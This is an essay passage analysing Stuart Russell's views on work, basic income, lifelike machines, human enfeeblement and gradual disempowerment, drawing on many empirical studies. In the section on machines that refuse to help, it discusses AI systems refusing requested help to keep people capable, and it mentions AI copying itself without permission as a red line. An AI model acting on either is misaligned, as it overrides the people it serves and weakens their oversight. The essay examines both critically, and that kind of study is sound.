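Basic-income trials give some idea of what people do with unconditional money. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep it if they found a job. In a phone survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. But only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the control group answered, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who responded.

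In a larger American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with the larger payment worked between one and two hours a week less than the others, and that the biggest increase was in their leisure time. They had good reasons to keep working, since the money was temporary and not enough to live on. Neither trial can show what people would do if there were no jobs to go back to, which is the case that worries Russell.

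Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2022) came closer to separating work from income in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. They divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups: one had paid work, one received the same value in cash without working, and one was a control. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is good evidence for Russell's view that people want something useful to do. But people in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill the day, so work may have meant more to them than it would to someone free to study or travel.

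People may need only a little paid work to get its mental health benefits. Kamerāde, Wang, Burchell and colleagues (2019), in *A shorter working week for everyone*, followed more than 70,000 British adults between 2009 and 2018. When unemployed people moved into jobs of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent on average, and longer hours brought no clear further gain. The researchers couldn't assign people to jobs at random, so some may have found work because they were already feeling better. But if eight hours a week is enough, Keynes's three-hour shifts, which he equated with a fifteen-hour week, would provide more than enough work.

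Retirement is harder for Russell to explain. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used German survey data to follow people as they retired. Those who had been unemployed for a long time became more satisfied with their lives, although they had no more work than before. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little. Their explanation is that society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have jobs, so retirement ends the shame of not having one. If they are right, some of the misery of unemployment comes from being out of work while everybody else has a job, and that part might fade if nobody had one. But pensioners usually have decades of work to look back on, unlike a twenty-year-old who never expected to have a job.

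An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine defends a life without work. It argues that technological unemployment is "what we have been planning all along", since people invented the wheel and the plough to toil less. The essay accepts that losing a job now harms people's dignity, but blames a culture that equates paid work with having a role in society. It proposes separating income from employment, through a tax system that prevents huge accumulations of wealth, and teaching people how to use their leisure. It concedes that some will still waste their time, but argues that they will at least have the chance to do better. The main risk it identifies is that governments could keep an idle population quiet with entertainment and put off demands for democracy.

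On this evidence, Russell is right that most people now do better with some useful activity than with money alone, but that activity may not have to be a paid service. Volunteering, raising children and running a football club can all be useful to others. No society has tried replacing jobs with such activities, so the available studies provide little evidence on whether it would work.

### Machines that imitate people

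The economy Russell envisions also depends on machines staying out of interpersonal services, and he argues in his book that making imitation humans is a bad idea if being human is the main thing we have to offer. He quotes Alan Turing's hope that nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, because the results would have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers. Russell regards lifelike robots as a form of dishonesty, since they appeal directly to our emotions and may convince us that they have real intelligence. People would find it much easier to switch off a squat grey box than a machine with a face. He worries especially about small children in the care of machines that seem to love them but don't. He suggests a robot shaped like a centaur instead, with four legs and two arms.

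Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that posing as a human should be one of the "red lines" for AI systems, along with copying themselves without permission and advising terrorists on biological weapons. A ban on posing as a human would protect people from deception, but it might not protect jobs, because many people will confide in something they know is a machine. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

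Some of these systems seem to help. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression, a much larger improvement than in the control group. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist, which shows that people can form such a bond with a machine that doesn't pretend to be human. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist.

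Heavy use may have different effects. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers chose what kind of chatbot people used but not how long they used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

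These results cast doubt on Russell's list of safe professions. He told Handelsblatt that many jobs in the modern economy are "language in, language out" and will become more vulnerable as AI improves. Psychotherapy, coaching and tutoring fit that description because they consist largely of talking. Care that involves touch and physical presence looks safer for now, because automating it would require a capable robot as well as fluent language.

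Russell told Handelsblatt that society could reserve some professions for people by law, and agreed with his interviewer that politicians would protect their own profession first. Such a law would preserve jobs but might not preserve workers' sense of being useful. Climbers can enjoy climbing Everest even though a helicopter could take them up, because they climb for their own benefit. A therapist, however, works for the patient's benefit, and would have less reason to be proud of the job if the patient would have preferred a machine.

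## Could people lose the ability to run their own civilization?

People could be happy, with or without jobs, and still forget how to run the systems that keep them alive. Russell calls this enfeeblement, the loss of human competence, autonomy and will through long dependence on machines. He told CNN (2023) that losing the incentive to learn would be "another form of catastrophe". Keynes doesn't raise this problem, and Russell illustrates it with a story by E. M. Forster instead.

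### Forster's story

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in identical rooms deep underground, where the Machine provides food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on old Australian music, knows several thousand people but rarely meets any of them in person. Her son Kuno strengthens his muscles by walking along railway platforms, then climbs a disused ventilation shaft to the surface without a permit. The Machine's Mending Apparatus drags him back down, and the Central Committee threatens to put him out in the open air to die.

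Years later, the Machine starts to break down. People complain about the gasping noises in their music and the smell of their bathwater, then get used to them. Eventually the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, but the station is in France and it is too late to learn. The Machine stops, and Vashti and Kuno die with the rest of their city.

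Russell's summary, in which ritual gradually replaces engineering, is accurate but incomplete. Forster writes that people served the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and that nobody in the world understood the whole of it. But his characters still learn. They give and attend lectures all day, and each engineer knows one part of the Machine. More education of this kind would not have saved them, because they have lost direct experience of the world. A famous lecturer warns the audience against first-hand ideas and recommends studying the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators.

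The people in Forster's story didn't become weak entirely by choice. The authorities kill infants who look likely to grow up strong, and the Committee refuses to let Kuno become a father. Russell quotes Kuno's speech against the Machine but cuts the words "now it compels us to worship it". Russell is worried about people who freely hand their affairs over to machines, and the story supports that worry less than his summary suggests.

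Russell also leaves out the hopeful part of the ending. Kuno has met people living on the surface, hidden in the mist and ferns, and he dies believing they will never rebuild the Machine. Vashti expects some fool to start it again tomorrow. If Kuno is right, humanity survives because a few people never depended on the Machine.

The cruise ship from Russell's article with Bouée also appears in *Human Compatible*, where machines run it and the voyage never ends, "exactly as envisaged in the film *WALL-E*". In the film, the voyage does end, with the passengers returning to Earth and planting crops. *WALL-E* still fits Russell's worry better than Forster's story does, because he thinks dependence on machines would be bad even if they worked perfectly for ever. Forster's characters die because the Machine breaks, so a backup system might have saved them. The passengers in *WALL-E* are comfortable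 and safe on board, and a backup system would only prolong their dependence.

### The trillion years

Russell points out that books can't run a civilization. Somebody has to read and understand them, so every generation has had to teach the next. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on teaching and learning, or ten years for each of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. Machines can now act on knowledge as well as store it. Once they can run everything, people will no longer have a practical reason to pass their knowledge on, and Russell thinks it would be very hard to start teaching again after they stopped.

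Russell's figure of a trillion person-years makes the potential loss sound larger than it is. People spent most of that time teaching the same things over and over, because every child has to learn to talk and count. Educating the roughly eight billion people alive today from scratch, at ten years each, would take 80 billion person-years, or 8 per cent of Russell's total. The machines would still have the knowledge and could do the teaching. People would be in serious trouble if the machines failed suddenly, as in Forster's story, or if nobody wanted to learn any more.

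Russell thinks people might stop wanting to learn because of what he calls a tragedy of the commons. Years of study may seem pointless to any one person when machines already have the skills, but if everyone thinks this way, humanity loses its autonomy.

A simple example, with invented numbers that are not Russell's, shows how this could happen. Suppose that a town has 1,000 people, and that learning how its machines work costs each person 10 units of well-being in effort. Each person who learns makes the town a little better at supervising its machines, which is worth 0.05 units to everybody. If $n$ people learn, each of them ends up with

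$$0.05n-10$$

and everyone else gets $0.05n$. If the whole town learns, each person is 40 units better off than if nobody does. But your own learning costs you 10 units and brings you back only 0.05, so you do better by skipping it, whatever your neighbours do. Now suppose that the skill also earns you 30 units in wages. You would learn it for the money, and the town would benefit without anybody having planned it. When machines take over the job, the wage disappears and so does the town's supply of people who understand the machines.

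The example assumes that every extra learner helps equally. If 50 experts could supervise the machines as well as 1,000, the town could compensate them for their effort with half a unit per person. A small group of experts could probably keep the power stations running, but if they also decided what the machines should do, everyone else would have to trust them. Russell wants most people to stay capable, which is much harder to pay for.

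Russell also blames "myopic, lazy humans", which is a separate problem. The townspeople in the example are neither lazy nor short-sighted, and they still stop learning. Short-sighted people would neglect even skills that would benefit them personally. Russell's example of short-sightedness is a species of sloth that seems to have become addicted to a Valium-like substance in its food and can't be bothered to breed. He repeats it in an interview quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. A reminder or a deadline might help short-sighted people, but the townspeople need payment or a rule that binds everybody.

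Economists have modeled a similar problem. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) illustrates their model with a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis, learning about the patient and adding slightly to medical knowledge. If an AI agent supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well, but nothing is added to medical knowledge. As general knowledge declines, the AI's advice also gets worse, because it draws on the same knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can eventually vanish, but only if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response.

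In the economists' model, machines get worse without human knowledge, whereas in Russell's argument they keep working without us. An AI that made its own discoveries could prevent the collapse in the model but make Russell's problem worse, because people would have even less reason to learn.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it belongs to the same cohort, which chooses its effort once per period, whereas real communities include older people who can teach the young. This is a good objection to Russell too, since he writes as if the chain of teaching could break in a single generation. Older people could preserve knowledge for several decades, but the young would still have to want to learn it.

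### Skills with and without AI

The evidence so far on how far people cut their effort comes from short studies, and some of the most worrying results concern experienced doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a change in workload could explain part of the drop.

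The effect on students' learning depends on what the AI does. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

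A carefully designed tutor can do better than that. Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students remembered later. These students also had a course to pass, the kind of incentive Russell expects to disappear.

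In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Those who had an AI assistant weren't significantly faster than those who worked alone, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

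In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They found that the players' decisions improved markedly after AI programs began to beat the best humans. So people don't necessarily give up a skill when machines surpass them. But professional Go players still compete against one another for money and prestige without a computer's help, so they still have reasons to learn.

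These studies support one part of Russell's argument, that people can lose skills or fail to gain them when a machine does the thinking. They can't show what would happen over generations. The Polish doctors had learned their trade without AI and worked in a profession that could notice the decline and respond to it. A generation that grew up with AI might do much worse, or its schools might learn to use AI tutors well. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that individual habits can add up to change whole societies, for example if people ask chatbots about shared events instead of remembering them together. That is plausible, but nobody has followed a society long enough to find out. Researchers would need to test how well successive groups of young people perform without AI over many years, and record which new skills had replaced the old ones.

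### Machines that refuse to help

Under Russell's control proposal, machines exist only to satisfy human preferences. If people prefer to stay competent, the machines should therefore sometimes refuse to help. Russell gives this answer in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, where he says a properly designed machine would make people tie their own shoelaces. In *Human Compatible*, he is less confident that this would work. He expects machines to insist that people keep control of their own well-being, but fears that people will overrule them.

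People could easily lose the ability to run their own civilization, because Russell's proposal is designed to leave them in charge of the machines. Someone who asks a machine for help every morning gives it evidence that they want the help. If the machine treats the request as momentary laziness and refuses, its owner can switch it off or buy one that complies. Refusals will therefore protect people's skills only if people have already agreed to accept them.

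The problem gets harder over time, because Russell's machines are supposed to serve the current preferences of living people. People who have depended on machines all their lives may sincerely prefer to keep doing so, and a machine that refused to help them would go against their preferences. Russell told the World Economic Forum that moral philosophy has no good answer to whether one should act for a person as they are now or as they will become.

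Russell's book contains a partial solution in the legend of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knew the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. People who still value their skills could likewise instruct machines to refuse some kinds of help later. They can reasonably make that choice for themselves, but imposing it on their grandchildren is harder to justify.

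### Sparta and shoelaces

Russell concludes that the solution is cultural, not technical. He wants a movement to make people value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence and dependency, and he describes it as a modern, cultural version of Sparta's military ethos.

Sparta is a useful comparison because its citizens didn't live by their own labour. The helots, a subject population, farmed the land for them, much as machines might support everyone in future. The citizens still trained hard, but they needed to fight wars and keep the helots down, so Sparta doesn't show that a culture can keep people capable after the need has gone. Forster uses Sparta differently, comparing the killing of strong infants in his story to the Spartans' supposed practice of leaving weak ones to die on Mount Taygetus.

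Russell acknowledges that his remedy, a campaign for autonomy, would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale". Earlier, he warns that such engineering is risky and calls for "extreme caution". In the same chapter as that warning, he looks for acceptable ways to change what people want and suggests experiences such as travel, which may change their preferences but not in a predictable direction. His campaign doesn't meet that standard because it is meant to change preferences in a particular direction. He adds that we might need superintelligent machines to help design the campaign and find the right balance for each person, which would itself be a form of dependence on machines.

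Russell could be accused of paternalism here. Parents may refuse to tie a child's shoelaces because the child will eventually have to do it alone, but adults can decide for themselves whether a skill is worth having. Russell recognizes the problem and asks whether superior machines will treat humanity like a child for ever. He suspects not, partly because people can switch machines off, which children can't do to their parents. But this answer depends on people being willing to switch the machines off, and by then they might have forgotten how to live without them.

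Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, doubted that the problem was so serious. He suggested that people would go on learning out of curiosity, perhaps with AI that made education more entertaining. Russell replied that scientific curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture rather than natural, noting that children raised by wolves don't write poetry or study physics. The comparison is weak because such children grew up without language or human company, while people supported by machines would have libraries, teachers and each other. It shows that curiosity depends on culture, but it doesn't show that the culture would die out without an economic reason to maintain it.

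Wiblin then asked why people shouldn't leave everything to well-tested machines and throw parties. Russell answered that people find fulfilment in whatever their society teaches them to value. He mentioned the Incas, who he believed dragged ropes of thorns across their tongues, although the well-known carvings of this ritual are Maya. He also cited *Never Let Me Go*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about clones who accept that they exist to provide organs. Russell's answer is a strong reply to anyone who thinks contentment proves that a life is good. But if culture can make people content with almost anything, contented Spartans wouldn't prove Russell right either. He told Wiblin he had no solution to enfeeblement.

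Some remedies require much less preference engineering than a new Sparta. Most countries already make children go to school, and schools can give exams in which students aren't allowed to use AI. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often to keep up the skill. Hospitals could do something similar for doctors. The MIT Stone Center describes a more drastic policy based on the economists' model, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. It would be hard to win support for the cap, since it would mean giving patients worse advice today to protect knowledge that might not be in danger.

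Russell's cultural movement may already have some support. The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert* (2026) reports his view that taking over all of somebody's cognitive functions makes them "less than a human being" and that young people are pushing back. If he is right about them, nobody had to engineer their preferences to make them resist.

### Influence without enfeeblement

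A population could keep all its skills and still lose control of its future. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI ever rebels. Countries that live on oil are a rough precedent, since governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens are often less accountable to them.

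Imagining the Digital Future's *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence* raises a related worry, that technology may come to determine outcomes without people taking part in the decisions. This could happen well before people lose any skills. A bank manager, for example, might still be an excellent judge of borrowers long after the bank has handed loan decisions to software.

Russell's remedy would not be enough in this case. A nation of highly trained people could still be powerless if nobody needed their work or had to listen to them. They would also need legal rights over the machines, such as ownership, a vote on how companies and governments use them, or the power to shut them down. But if people lost their competence, they would have trouble using those rights, because they couldn't tell whether the machines were serving them well.
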